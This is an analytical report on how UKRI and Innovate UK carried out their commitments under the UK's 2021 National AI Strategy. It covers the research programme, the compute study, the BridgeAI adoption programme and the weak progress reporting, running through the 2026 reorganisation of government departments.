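# Innovate UK's commitments under the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy

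## What the Strategy assigned, and how progress was to be reported

Innovate UK, the United Kingdom's national innovation agency, funds and supports businesses that want to turn new science and technology into products and services. Its *Plan for Action for UK Business Innovation* (2021) describes the agency's job as driving productivity and economic growth. Innovate UK is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a larger public body that also contains the country's research councils.

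In September 2021 the British government published the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence. It gave part of the work to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and through UKRI to Innovate UK. They were to fund AI research, study how much computing power the country would need, encourage businesses to use AI, and make the technology more trustworthy. The government wrote most of these commitments for UKRI as a whole, and largely left open who inside UKRI would do the work and how they would pay for it.

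### UKRI, Innovate UK and their sponsor

UKRI is the national agency that invests in science and research. According to the UK government's *UK Research and Innovation* page, it brings together seven research councils, Innovate UK and Research England, which funds English universities. It is an executive non-departmental public body, so it runs its own affairs but answers to a sponsoring department and gets its budget through that department.

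A promise made in UKRI's name may be carried out by one research council, by Innovate UK, or by both through a shared programme. For example, in the Innovation Funding Service's *Engineering Biology Investor Partnerships Round 1*, a grant competition that opened on 1 October 2026, Innovate UK is investing up to £8 million, as part of UKRI, under a UKRI programme.

Until the summer of 2026 the sponsor was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was created in 2023. UKRI accounted for 64% of the £15.5 billion that DSIT spent in 2025-26, according to *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026), an overview by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. For 2026-27 DSIT had budgeted £9.25 billion of capital for UKRI, about three fifths of the department's capital budget.

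On 21 July 2026, the government announced that it was breaking up DSIT. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). BIST now sponsors UKRI, which still includes Innovate UK. The Institute for Government, a think tank, observed that most of DSIT's functions were going back to where they had been before 2023, and found it hard to see why.

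### Three pillars and four commitments

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) succeeded the AI Sector Deal of 2018, an agreement worth nearly £1 billion between the government and the AI sector. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, and Nadine Dorries, then secretary of state for digital and culture, signed the foreword. The strategy's plans fall under three pillars. Pillar 1 covers the long-term needs of AI in Britain, such as skills, research, data, computing power and finance. Pillar 2 aims to spread the benefits of AI to all sectors and regions, mostly by getting more organisations to use it. Pillar 3 covers governance, including regulation, technical standards, safety and AI assurance (measuring and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted).

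Each pillar of the Strategy ends with a numbered list of actions, with twelve in the first, seven in the second and ten in the third. A summary near the front groups the main actions by deadline: three months, six months, and "12 months and beyond". UKRI or Innovate UK has a leading role in four of the commitments.

| Commitment | Pillar and action | Wording | Lead body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
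| National AI Research and Innovation (R&I) Programme | Pillar 1, action 1 | Launch a programme to "align funding programmes across UKRI Research Councils and Innovate UK", with new investment in fundamental research and in particular applications | UKRI | 12 months and beyond |
| Compute needs study | Pillar 1, action 6 | Publish a report on "compute capacity needs to support AI innovation, commercialisation and deployment" | Office for AI and UKRI | 6 months |
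| Adoption programme | Pillar 2, action 1 | Launch a programme for the "development and adoption of AI technologies in high-potential, lower-AI maturity sectors" | Office for AI and UKRI | 12 months and beyond |
| Trustworthy AI | Pillar 3, action 5 | Support "new capabilities around trustworthiness, acceptability, adoptability, and transparency of AI technologies" | None stated; the work runs through UKRI's National AI R&I Programme | 12 months and beyond |

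The Strategy names Innovate UK in only one of its 29 numbered actions, the first, as one of the bodies whose funding the new programme was to align. The running text cites Innovate UK's analysis of why AI projects struggle to reach the market, and separately mentions work it was doing with the British Business Bank, under the earlier Innovation Strategy, on how businesses find their way around public support. Neither passage gives it a new AI duty. On its wording, the Strategy does not make Innovate UK solely responsible for any of the four commitments.

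The lead bodies are less clear than they look in a table. The numbered action for the compute study names no lead; the chapter text pairs UKRI with the Office for AI, the government unit then in charge of AI policy. The summary describes the adoption programme as a joint programme of the Office for AI and UKRI, while the numbered action describes it as part of UKRI's National AI R&I Programme, and a later official could cite either description. The sentence on trustworthy AI does not mention UKRI, which is responsible for that work only because it owns the Programme.

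Two of the other three commitments depended on that Programme, at least on one reading. Ministers also expected it to guide a public repository of AI challenges and to support safety through its work on AI theory.

None of the four commitments had a budget or a numerical target, although the government gave specific figures for money it had already committed, such as £172 million through UKRI for the Hartree National Centre for Digital Innovation and £46 million for the Turing AI Fellowships. Some commitments were also worded more loosely than others. It is easy to check whether a programme has launched, but almost any activity could satisfy a promise to "support the continuing development" of something. Only the compute report, due by about March 2022, had a deadline that could be missed, because "12 months and beyond" has no end date.

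This vagueness can reasonably be defended, because ministers presented the document as a statement of intent for a decade and said that detailed, measurable plans would follow. It also came out shortly before a Spending Review, in which the Treasury settles departments' budgets. Slides by Tom Rodden, a computer scientist who was advising the government at the time, list an Action Plan on monitoring and delivery, "including the level of investment in AI", as the intended step after the Spending Review. If the follow-up arrived as described, the gaps in the table would not matter much.

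### What ministers promised to report

The first part of the follow-up was a plan for carrying out the Strategy. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), a written statement to Parliament dated 22 September 2021, the government said that the Office for AI would publish an "execution and monitoring plan" to track the Strategy's success and the wider effects of AI. In the Strategy's introduction, the government said the detailed plans would come "later this year", meaning by the end of 2021, but in the closing chapter it said only that they would come in "the near future".

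The government also promised to publish quantitative indicators, separately from the Strategy and at regular intervals, to be open about its progress and hold itself to account. Together with feedback from people working in AI, the indicators would allow it to change course if it was falling short.

The Strategy made the Office for AI, a joint unit of the digital and business departments, responsible for overseeing and monitoring delivery. Because the Office also jointly led the compute study and the adoption programme, it would have been reporting on its own work.

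The AI Council, an independent committee of experts from industry, universities and the public sector, was the outside check. The government had set it up in 2019, and it met four times a year. Ministers said they would renew and strengthen it, and gave it the task of "holding the government to account on the actions contained in the strategy". It was not well equipped for that because it had no basis in statute, its role was advisory, and its secretariat was the Office for AI, the unit whose delivery it was supposed to scrutinise.

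### The 2022 Action Plan

The UK government's *National AI Strategy: AI Action Plan* (2022) appeared on 18 July 2022, ten months after the Strategy and more than half a year behind the earlier of the two timetables. It is easy to confuse with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which a different government published in 2025.

The document is mostly a progress report. Under each pillar, it lists what departments and agencies had done, first against promises in the Strategy and then as newer activity, under the label "Since publishing the Strategy". The first two pillars give funding figures for many of the entries. Short passages set out priorities for the following twelve months in general terms. Ministers called the document the first update since the Strategy and said they would update it every year.

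The 2022 Action Plan did not include the indicators. Instead, the government wrote that it was committed to developing suitable metrics, was gathering baseline data on the size of the UK's AI sector, and would return to the evidence in later editions. Data on the sector's size would not show whether UKRI had launched a programme, since an industry can grow with or without one. The plan also omitted the overall level of investment that Rodden's slides had led people to expect. It gave sums for individual schemes and a total of £2.3 billion invested since 2014, the same total the government had given ten months earlier.

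The document's entries are hard to match to the Strategy's actions, which is its main weakness for anyone tracking a particular promise. It drops the action numbers and groups the entries under broad aims, such as giving innovators access to data and computing power. It also mixes work promised in 2021 with work that was not, such as the Rural Payments Agency's crop map and the tax authority's plan to write its own AI strategy.

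Some promises are easy enough to trace. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government expert body, had published its roadmap for AI assurance, and the Ministry of Defence had published its AI strategy. A white paper on regulating AI, due in early 2022, had moved to "towards the end of the year", without any remark on the delay. UKRI's four commitments come out worse:

- The National AI R&I Programme is absent by name. The entries on research cover other UKRI spending, including £6.8 million for the Software Sustainability Institute and a larger investment, of unstated size, in The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science.
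- On compute, the digital department had launched a review of the "Future of Compute". The Turing had led a separate review of the infrastructure that AI research needs, with UKRI's support, as an input to it. A generous reader could take the Turing's review as the report due in March 2022. A stricter one would say that the government had answered a promise to publish a study by starting another.
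- The joint adoption programme isn't there under that description. The nearest thing is an Innovate UK entry: £35 million for businesses to use AI in a wide range of applications, with details to follow over the summer.
- For trustworthy AI, UKRI's Arts and Humanities Research Council had launched an £8.5 million research programme on AI ethics and regulation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The entry does not tie the money to the National AI R&I Programme, through which this work was supposed to run.

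The work had not necessarily stopped. Innovate UK is more visible here than in the Strategy, with the £35 million and, jointly with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, an online directory of AI companies and funders called W(AI)finder. But a reader in July 2022 could not have marked each of the four rows in the table above as "done", "late" or "dropped".

### No second edition

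The yearly updates do not seem to have happened. In September 2026, more than four years after the UK government published its *National AI Strategy: AI Action Plan*, the publication history on the plan's landing page listed only the original release of 18 July 2022. It is harder to be sure about the indicators, because the government had said it would publish them separately, and departments release many statistics. The 2022 edition contained no indicators, and the later editions in which ministers planned to return to the subject had not appeared on that page.

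The bodies that were to do the monitoring did not last either. The AI Council's agenda for April 2023 included an update on the Strategy and the government's AI priorities for the year (AI Council, 2023). Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, talked to members about the new regulatory framework and the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team the government had just set up to work on AI safety. According to the UK government's *AI Council* page, the Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, 21 months into the ten-year plan.

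The UK government announced that members' terms were ending and that DSIT was assembling a wider group of expert advisers on a range of subjects, including AI. It invited the former members to advise as individuals. This may well have given the department better technical advice, since the field had changed a lot since 2019. But it didn't replace the other function, because advisers whom a department consults individually have no standing to ask in public why a programme is late.

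The Office for AI, which Parliament had been told would track the Strategy, then stopped operating under its own name. In early 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the separate branding was ending because AI had become central to the work of DSIT as a whole, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology. The unit's staff and duties continued within DSIT, and by April 2024 the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page described the Office as part of the department's AI Policy Directorate.

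### A new plan with its own scorecard

A general election in July 2024 brought in a Labour government, which started over with its own plan. It announced the work on 26 July in a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), and commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write the plan. The government published the finished plan, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, in January 2025, with 50 recommendations, alongside an official response to each.

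Reporting on this plan has been far better. The government published a progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), and on 29 January 2026 it added a public dashboard showing the status of every action. By its own count, the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. Nobody produced a similar figure for the 29 actions of 2021, and this one covers only the later plan, so it is not a good measure of how British AI policy has turned out since the Strategy.

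The update on the 50 actions can't serve as a progress report on the 2021 Strategy. Different people drew up the actions more than three years later, and the update mentions neither the Strategy nor UKRI. Where the two lists cover the same subject, their commitments differ. On compute, the Strategy committed to publishing a study of needs. By January 2025 the UK government was promising a long-term compute strategy, followed by a goal of expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Progress towards that goal wouldn't show whether the study was published on time.

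The closest link is BridgeAI, the Innovate UK programme that grew out of the adoption commitment. The One Year On update describes plans from the Autumn Budget of 2025 to expand BridgeAI so that it supports thousands of businesses before the end of the Parliament, but does not cover what the programme had achieved up to then.

In the foreword, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. The introduction makes a slightly weaker claim, that it had "met our commitments against" 38 of them. Under that wording, an action counts if the government did what it had agreed to do about a recommendation, which may be less than the recommendation itself. The government also made this assessment itself.

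Responsibility for AI strategy moved again under the changes of July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, AI strategy passed to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI Taskforce is to drive it, and UKRI went to BIST. Innovate UK's sponsoring department therefore no longer runs AI strategy. The arrangement is similar to that of 2021, when two departments had to share a unit to do so. The fact sheet contains no provision for reporting on the 2021 commitments.

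## The national research and innovation programme

The first numbered action in the Strategy was UKRI's National AI R&I Programme. Ministers thought British AI research was already world class, but that the country was not putting enough of it to use. They described the research landscape as "rich but siloed". Each research council funds its own disciplines and Innovate UK funds businesses, so an idea that starts as mathematics and becomes a product may need money from several bodies in turn.

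The National AI Research and Innovation Programme was meant to work across all of UKRI's councils, involve businesses of every size, and align the councils' funding programmes with Innovate UK's.

### Five aims

The UK government set five aims for the Programme:

- Develop new AI technologies, through basic research on subjects such as low-power AI, reasoning and difficult kinds of data, and through work on making AI trustworthy.
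- Encourage adventurous research, with a route for high-risk ideas and follow-on funding for the most promising ones.
- Build capacity, by recruiting and training AI researchers and adding data scientists and software engineers.
- Connect people working on AI, by setting up groups of researchers and innovators around the country, with The Alan Turing Institute as the hub. The Turing would coordinate the Programme and help businesses and departments reach expertise and facilities, including the Catapults, a network of technology centres.
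- Support AI companies and the adoption of AI, with programmes on priorities such as health and net zero, work with the public sector, and innovation projects in private firms.

The government did not name Innovate UK in any of the programme's five aims. But supporting AI companies and adoption was close to Innovate UK's usual work, and it also had a part, through the Catapults in its portfolio, in the plan to connect people. The other three aims were mainly work for the research councils, although follow-on funding could have come from either the councils or Innovate UK.

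### The money arrived as separate schemes

The 2022 Action Plan did not name the Programme, but it reported new money for some of the same aims. The Treasury had announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI and extra money to double the number of Turing World-Leading Researcher Fellows. UKRI's larger investment in the Alan Turing Institute would let it connect to new research hubs and coordinate AI research across the country.

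The increase for the Turing came through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which leads for UKRI on AI. In its September 2022 delivery plan, EPSRC (2022) put the increase at at least £10 million a year. It also planned up to eight AI hubs, at a cost of £80 million, and gave itself the task of "creating the conditions for" an integrated programme in AI and data science, rather than launching one. At a public event on 2 December, more than a year after the Strategy, EPSRC (2022) told researchers that UKRI would "build towards a unified UKRI AI Programme".

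UKRI does not appear to have launched a programme under the name used in the 2021 strategy, but it funded most of the programme's aims through the schemes below. The figures for the joint call on responsible AI come from *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), a University of Cambridge notice for applicants. The other figures come from EPSRC and UKRI.

| Scheme | Public money | Who ran it | Innovate UK's part |
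|---|---|---|---|
| AI research hubs | Up to £80 million | EPSRC | None stated |
| AI doctoral training centres | £117 million | UKRI | None stated |
| Further round of Turing World-Leading Researcher Fellowships | £20 million | EPSRC | None stated |
| Call on responsible and trustworthy AI | £31.2 million | Three research councils and Innovate UK | Joint call; share not stated |
| AI Technology Missions | £110 million | UKRI, through the Technology Missions Fund | Partner in the fund; £35 million more from its core budget for BridgeAI |

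These sums should not be added together. The AI missions also included an investment in responsible AI, so the last two rows may overlap.

EPSRC opened two calls for hubs in November 2022. One was for up to three hubs on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI. The other was for up to six, working either on messy real-world data or on the use of AI in science and engineering. Each hub would run for five years, and together they would cost £100 million, of which EPSRC would pay 80%. EPSRC expected its panel to choose hubs across both calls that complemented one another.

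That is a form of alignment, but within one council. The second of these calls, UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research*, described the investment as part of EPSRC's own delivery plan. The link with the Turing was also looser than ministers had described in 2021. EPSRC expected but did not require every hub to have or develop ties with the institute, and the Turing would not support individual bids.

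UKRI announced that the doctoral money, which followed an earlier £100 million in 2018, went to 12 centres at 16 universities. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in February 2024 and promised to write with more detail on AI doctoral funding. In that letter, Donelan (2024) put UKRI's AI portfolio at more than £1 billion. Feryal Clark, a minister in the next government, also gave a figure of over £1 billion that October, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Clark listed doctoral training, the Turing, BridgeAI and two programmes on responsible AI, but did not mention a national programme.

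The Technology Missions Fund came closest to the pooled funding of 2021. According to UKRI, it was worth £320 million from 2022-23 to 2024-25, with £110 million for AI and £70 million each for engineering biology, quantum technologies and future telecommunications. All seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK took part, under one board and one responsible official. UKRI does not say how much of the AI money went through Innovate UK. The only sum it attributes to the agency is £35 million for BridgeAI, which was in addition to the £110 million.

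UKRI also tied this fund directly to the Strategy. When it announced the first £250 million on 10 March 2023, it said the AI missions were "helping to implement the National AI Strategy", according to the Henry Royce Institute's *UKRI announces £250m to secure the UK’s world-leading position* (2023). UKRI expected private investors to match the £250 million. Its ambitious targets included a 2% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 from the use of AI in sectors such as transport, energy and farming. It would be hard to show that a £110 million research fund had caused such a cut, because so much else affects emissions.

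There was probably more coordination in practice than the table suggests. According to UKRI, one EPSRC team is responsible for the hubs, the fellowships, the doctoral centres and the Turing. At the December 2022 event, EPSRC placed all of these on one map with Innovate UK's programme. Whether a programme's parts fit together arguably matters more than its name, but applicants still had to work out which scheme suited them, and Innovate UK's support for businesses remained a separate programme with its own core budget.

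### The compute study

Ministers promised a study of computing needs because an earlier government report had suggested that Britain's large-scale computing was behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and because the gap between large companies and researchers was growing. The Office for AI and UKRI were to examine the needs of researchers, AI developers and organisations adopting AI, as well as wider effects such as those on the environment. The findings would inform UKRI's planning for digital research infrastructure, which includes computers, data storage, software and skilled staff. Innovate UK had no part in this work under the Strategy.

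In mid-March 2022, about when the report was due, Laird's *Survey* (2022) was still inviting researchers to take part in a survey on digital research infrastructure for AI, which the consultancy Technopolis was running for the Turing and UKRI. The results came out on 6 April 2023 in Technopolis Group's *Review of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* (2023). According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary in *So you want to build a world leading AI leading economy*, the UK would not become an AI superpower without substantial investment in this infrastructure.

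If this review counts as the promised report, it was about a year late. It dealt with the needs of people doing AI research and innovation, while the Strategy's question also included organisations that simply buy and use AI. The Future of Compute review was broader and was meant to lead to a long-term government plan. Together, the two reviews probably covered most of the original question.

They also had some effect on spending and planning. In slides from December 2023, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the UKRI council that runs large research facilities, responded to the Future of Compute review by describing work with DSIT on a £300 million investment. UKRI's *Digital Research Infrastructure Programme response to ‘Mapping federation journeys’ report* cited the same review as a reason to take a "federated approach" to the country's many facilities and their users.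 The sums were much larger by July 2025, when Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament that the government had committed £1 billion to expanding AI computing capacity and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer.

### UKRI's AI framework of 2026

On 19 February 2026 UKRI published its AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework, which it called its "first AI strategy". UKRI said the framework built on its 2021 document *Transforming our world with AI* and supported the current government's plans. It did not mention the National AI R&I Programme.

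The framework comes with £1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030, UKRI's largest single area of investment for the period. That is more than double the previous funding for AI, according to the UK Government's *More targeted R&D investment towards driving UK growth and jobs*. The total covers money aimed directly at the AI sector, and UKRI expects to spend more on AI through its other programmes. UKRI also highlighted three commitments that the government had already announced between July 2025 and January 2026: up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge.

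UKRI set six priorities, each with outcomes for 2031: developing AI technology, using AI in research, skills, innovation and adoption, responsible AI, and data and computing infrastructure. Most of the 2021 aims are recognisable in these priorities. The main additions are the use of AI as a tool for scientists and a separate priority for infrastructure. Few of the outcomes include numbers. For example, UKRI promises "measurable economic returns" without saying how large they should be.

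The text of UKRI's framework names the British Business Bank as a partner in supporting AI companies, but it does not name Innovate UK or give its share of the £1.6 billion. The work on innovation and adoption, which includes finding AI companies that could grow, attracting private money to them and paying for trials in particular sectors, is clearly within Innovate UK's remit. A month later, Innovate UK opened two funding calls for advanced AI, covering early-stage projects and preparation for larger ones, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *New Innovate UK opportunities to build the UK’s next wave* (2026).

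In July, UKRI (2026) published its delivery plan for 2026-27. In February it had said that a delivery plan for the AI framework would follow "shortly", but this plan covers the whole organisation and has only a short passage on AI. Some of its commitments are specific enough to check, including that at least 90% of the postgraduate students UKRI funds should have access to relevant AI training and that UKRI is to deliver at least four new national supercomputing services. Innovate UK will concentrate on companies built on major scientific or engineering breakthroughs, and will try out a scheme to help new university spin-outs attract investors. UKRI is also reviewing the Catapults and intends to decide on any changes during the year.

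The delivery plan is also the best evidence on whether funding streams have been aligned as the Strategy promised in 2021. UKRI is setting up single programmes for priority areas, each with one senior person responsible and a team drawn from across the councils, "rather than multiple programmes across UKRI councils". If this is "a genuinely new model", as UKRI says, the funding streams were still separate nearly five years after the Strategy.

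The new arrangements go further than anything UKRI did under the Strategy. A "UKRI AI Programme" now exists, at least in name, and Charlotte Deane, who also heads EPSRC, is responsible for it. UKRI used to confirm a settlement for each council and for Innovate UK, but it now divides its budget by purpose, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). This should make it easier to fund work that crosses organisational lines, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see what Innovate UK is spending on AI. 2026-27 is the first year of the new arrangements, and UKRI is still finalising many of its investment plans for it.

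Under the 2021 design, the Alan Turing Institute was to coordinate the Programme, but UKRI gives it no coordinating role in the 2026 framework and describes itself as the "linchpin" instead. In April 2024, an independent panel found that the institute's governance was holding it back as a national centre, despite the clear value of its work, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, a later midterm review, reported strong science but a need for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money.

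UKRI is left to check its own coordination. A parliamentary question in March 2026 was about how the technology secretary would measure UKRI's progress on the framework and keep Parliament informed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that UKRI would measure that progress, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

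## The adoption programme that became BridgeAI

When ministers wrote the Strategy's second pillar, they had a 2021 survey in which 27% of organisations had implemented AI. They wanted that share to grow and did not expect grants alone to achieve this. Innovate UK's analysis, part of UKRI's 2021 interim review of its AI portfolio, had found that finance was only one obstacle to selling AI. A developer can have a working product but no customers, and a farm or building firm may not know that AI could solve one of its problems, or whom to ask.

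The government gave the promised adoption programme four functions:

- Find and create openings for businesses to use AI, and for developers to build products that meet those needs.
- Give AI developers a way to start companies around new products, or to add to what they already sell.
- Bring businesses and developers together, so that the products fit the need and both sides develop and use them responsibly.
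- Encourage investors to learn about these markets, so that developers who need equity finance can raise it.

Half of this is help for companies that sell AI, although the Strategy included the programme among its measures to get more organisations to use AI. Most of what Innovate UK went on to fund also combined support for sellers and users.

### From £35 million to £100 million

The first funding was Innovate UK's £35 million in the 2022 Action Plan. The same plan listed the W(AI)finder directory, which can help firms that already know they want AI but does little for those that have never considered it.

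Innovate UK launched the full programme, BridgeAI, at an event in London on 26 April 2023, 19 months after the Strategy, with £100 million from its own budget and the Technology Missions Fund (Innovate UK, 2023). Innovate UK's share was £35 million, probably the same £35 million that appears in the 2022 Action Plan, which would leave about £65 million from the fund.

BridgeAI is recognisably the programme that ministers promised in 2021. Innovate UK chose four priority sectors (agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries) because they combined high potential with low use of AI, which is almost the wording of the commitment. Innovate UK also presented BridgeAI as support for the Strategy. But ministers had described a joint programme of the Office for AI and UKRI, and Innovate UK ran BridgeAI with delivery partners that did not include the Office.

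The programme launched with three partners: Digital Catapult, a technology centre for digital industries; the Hartree Centre, where STFC helps businesses use supercomputers and AI; and The Alan Turing Institute. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, joined later.

### How a business gets help

Businesses apply separately for each kind of support and can combine them. They often start with a feasibility study to find out whether an idea would work. In the first competition, which opened a month before the official launch, Innovate UK offered up to £5 million for studies lasting four to six months. Small and medium-sized firms in the four sectors could get up to £50,000 each if they worked with an AI developer or an academic organisation.

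One of the calls for larger projects was worth £32 million, according to *Innovate UK Launches £100m BridgeAI Programme*, a notice from Greater Lincolnshire LEP, a local business partnership. Single applicants could ask for up to £100,000, and groups of organisations for between £700,000 and £1.2 million. In January 2025, 120 smaller projects shared £7 million, an average of about £58,000 each, according to the UK Government's *Government puts AI to work for bakers, road workers and more*. They included a tool to predict a bakery's sales and reduce food waste, and another to predict where potholes will form.

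The grants cover only part of a project's cost. In one competition, *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors*, which closed in January 2025, small firms could claim up to 70% of their eligible costs, medium-sized firms up to 60% and large firms up to 50%. Innovate UK also would not fund projects that did not require research and development, so a builder who just wanted to buy existing AI software could not get a grant. The money pays for building or adapting a tool and having a user try it out. Any wider adoption has to come later, from customers who pay for the tool themselves.

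Most of the other support is advice, training or computing time. The take-up figures below come from Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026), the programme's third annual report.

| Support | What a business gets | Who runs it | Take-up by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Part of the cost of a project, from feasibility studies to joint research and development | Innovate UK | 824 organisations in 11 competitions |
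| Accelerators | Technical and business help for start-ups working on a problem set by a large organisation | Digital Catapult | 43 start-ups |
| Innovation Exchange | £50,000 to build a prototype for a named organisation | Innovate UK | 4 partnerships |
| Scientific advisers | Up to 16 hours with an expert | The Alan Turing Institute | 252 companies |
| Vouchers | Up to £15,000 of specialists' time, or up to £5,000 of access to a supercomputer | Hartree Centre | 90 vouchers |
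| Standards training | Courses on managing AI and information security; consultancy for some firms | BSI | 171 small and medium-sized firms |
| Skills courses | Online and in-person training | The partners | More than 1,700 courses completed |

Papermill, a design software company, won a £142,000 grant in a competition for AI that would raise productivity, and used the money to bring in an AI researcher and a software engineer. They developed DesignAI, a system that takes the address of an organisation's website, works out the organisation's colours, fonts, logos and general style, and generates matching templates. Papermill built a version for VeryConnect, a software provider that has to brand its platform for each client, and expected it to cut set-up time from around two hours to under five minutes. Papermill has since licensed parts of DesignAI commercially and released a browser extension.

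That is a good result for Papermill, and it fits the Strategy's aim for AI developers. It is weaker evidence of adoption, because the five-minute figure is an expectation rather than a measurement, and Innovate UK's account doesn't cover whether VeryConnect kept using the system.

FarmSmarter, which makes a phone app that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs, used far more of the programme. It started with technical advice from the Turing and vouchers for work with the Hartree Centre, which led to a feasibility grant to study a new way of training its models. It later joined an accelerator, where it worked with Nestlé on recognising cocoa diseases, and got supercomputer time to speed up that work. This combination is the best argument for BridgeAI's design, since a grant alone would not have given a small company the specialists or the large customer. The OECD's *Suggested policy measures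 for the United Kingdom* also favours this approach, on the grounds that financial support is likely to work better with advice and skills. But FarmSmarter's app is for smallholders in poorer countries, particularly in West Africa, so British farms may benefit little.

### Results to the end of 2025

By the end of 2025 BridgeAI had supported more than 5,000 organisations, funded more than 820 AI projects and allocated £74.6 million in grants, according to the summary of the annual report. On those figures, the average grant per project would be at most about £91,000.

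The number of projects is doubtful, however. The report's page on grants lists 417 projects involving 824 organisations for the same £74.6 million, or about £179,000 a project and £91,000 an organisation. The summary may have given the number of organisations as the number of projects by mistake. Or the larger figure may include work that firms did with vouchers or advisers, although the summary describes all of it as funded. Until Innovate UK explains the difference, 417 is the safer number for grants, because the grants page also gives the number of competitions and recipients.

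The annual report doesn't define "supported", so the 5,000 organisations may include both firms that spent a year on a funded project and firms that sent someone to a webinar. Elsewhere, the report refers to "hundreds of businesses" that BridgeAI has helped with their adoption of AI. Innovate UK's notice *BridgeAI priming the UK to seize AI opportunity* (July 2025) put the totals at 3,400 organisations and £73.8 million in grants. Between then and the end of the year, the programme therefore added some 1,600 organisations but only £0.8 million in grants, so nearly all of that growth must have come from cheaper help such as courses, events and advice.

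Digital Catapult wrote both this report and the one on the first year for Innovate UK. It also runs the accelerators, so the figures are self-reported and cover its own work and that of its partners, as is normal for an annual report.

Most of the figures count activity, such as courses finished and prototypes built, and a prototype can easily end up unused. The outcome figures rely largely on participants' own reports. Of the firms with a scientific adviser, 69% reported measurable technical or organisational progress, and 60% to 70% of voucher recipients reported lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency. The accelerators produced 43 prototypes and early products, but Digital Catapult appears to count only three continuing partnerships between a start-up and the organisation that set its problem (the entry reads "3 x").

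Some of the case studies describe lasting use. MapMortar, which speeds up the planning of energy improvements to buildings, used a feasibility grant to develop software that classifies building fronts from images. A major landlord piloted the software and then extended it to its whole portfolio. But Digital Catapult concludes that firms still find it hard to turn pilots into everyday use, that several of the funded products need longer support to reach the market, and that many businesses still make little or no use of AI.

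A proper test would compare firms that got help with similar firms that did not, and someone outside the consortium would have to run it. The annual report contains no such comparison, but one would be possible. The Turing received 483 applications for scientific advisers and supported 252 companies, so many businesses wanted the same help and did not get it.

### AI adoption across the country

The share of British businesses using AI rose from 15% in September 2024 to over 20% by June 2025, according to Office for National Statistics figures in Innovate UK's annual report. By June 2026 it was 25%, according to *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade body techUK.

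These figures are not comparable with the 27% of 2021, because the two surveys drew on different samples and asked different questions. The 2021 survey covered organisations that had "implemented" AI. The official one covers businesses of all sizes and leaves out finance firms, as the UK Government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) points out. If the numbers belonged to one series, AI use would have almost halved between 2021 and 2024, which is hard to believe when ChatGPT and its rivals were spreading through offices.

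AI use has risen since 2024, but BridgeAI can explain little of the increase. The UK has more than a million businesses with employees, so a rise of five percentage points means at least 50,000 more firms using AI. That is ten times the number of organisations BridgeAI had supported in total, some of which already made or used AI. Cheap generative tools are a much more likely cause. The programme could still have made a difference within its four sectors, but showing this would require data on those sectors from before and after, and a way to separate BridgeAI's effect from other changes.

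The national evidence does support the 2021 diagnosis. In government research, 71% of firms cited the lack of an identified use for AI as a barrier to adopting it, and 60% cited limited skills and expertise. Matching firms with developers and advisers is a sensible response to both barriers.

### Did the money reach every region?

Ministers had promised benefits for all regions and sectors. Digital Catapult's report doesn't break down the £74.6 million by region or nation, so readers can't tell from the total whether BridgeAI kept the promise on regions. Innovate UK does collect some of this information. In the AI skills competition, it asked all applicants for their registered addresses and said it wanted to fund projects in different locations. It didn't score the answer, and expected regional effects were only one item in a long list under a scored question on wider impact.

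The case studies include work well away from London. Papermill collaborated with the Glasgow Innovation Hub, and Foods Connected, which makes software for the food industry, used BridgeAI funding for a project with Queen's University Belfast and the food producer Finnebrogue. But Digital Catapult chose these examples to illustrate the programme's successes, and they don't show how the money was divided between regions. Digital Catapult itself recommends deepening "regional engagement" in future. On this part of the commitment, Innovate UK seems to have tried to reach the whole country but has not shown how far it succeeded.

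### A second £100 million

In November 2025, the government announced in *Budget backs technology firms to start-up, scale-up and stay in Britain* that BridgeAI would expand to more of the sectors in the Industrial Strategy, its plan for eight parts of the economy with high growth potential. The announcement did not include a figure for the cost.

The government announced the sum on 8 June 2026, at a summit on AI adoption. BridgeAI was to get £100 million out of a package of more than £200 million, according to the UK Government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The package also included £5 million for each AI Growth Zone (an area the government has chosen for new data centres) to help local firms adopt AI. That money could help with the regional promise, but it is separate from BridgeAI, and the government had already announced it in January.

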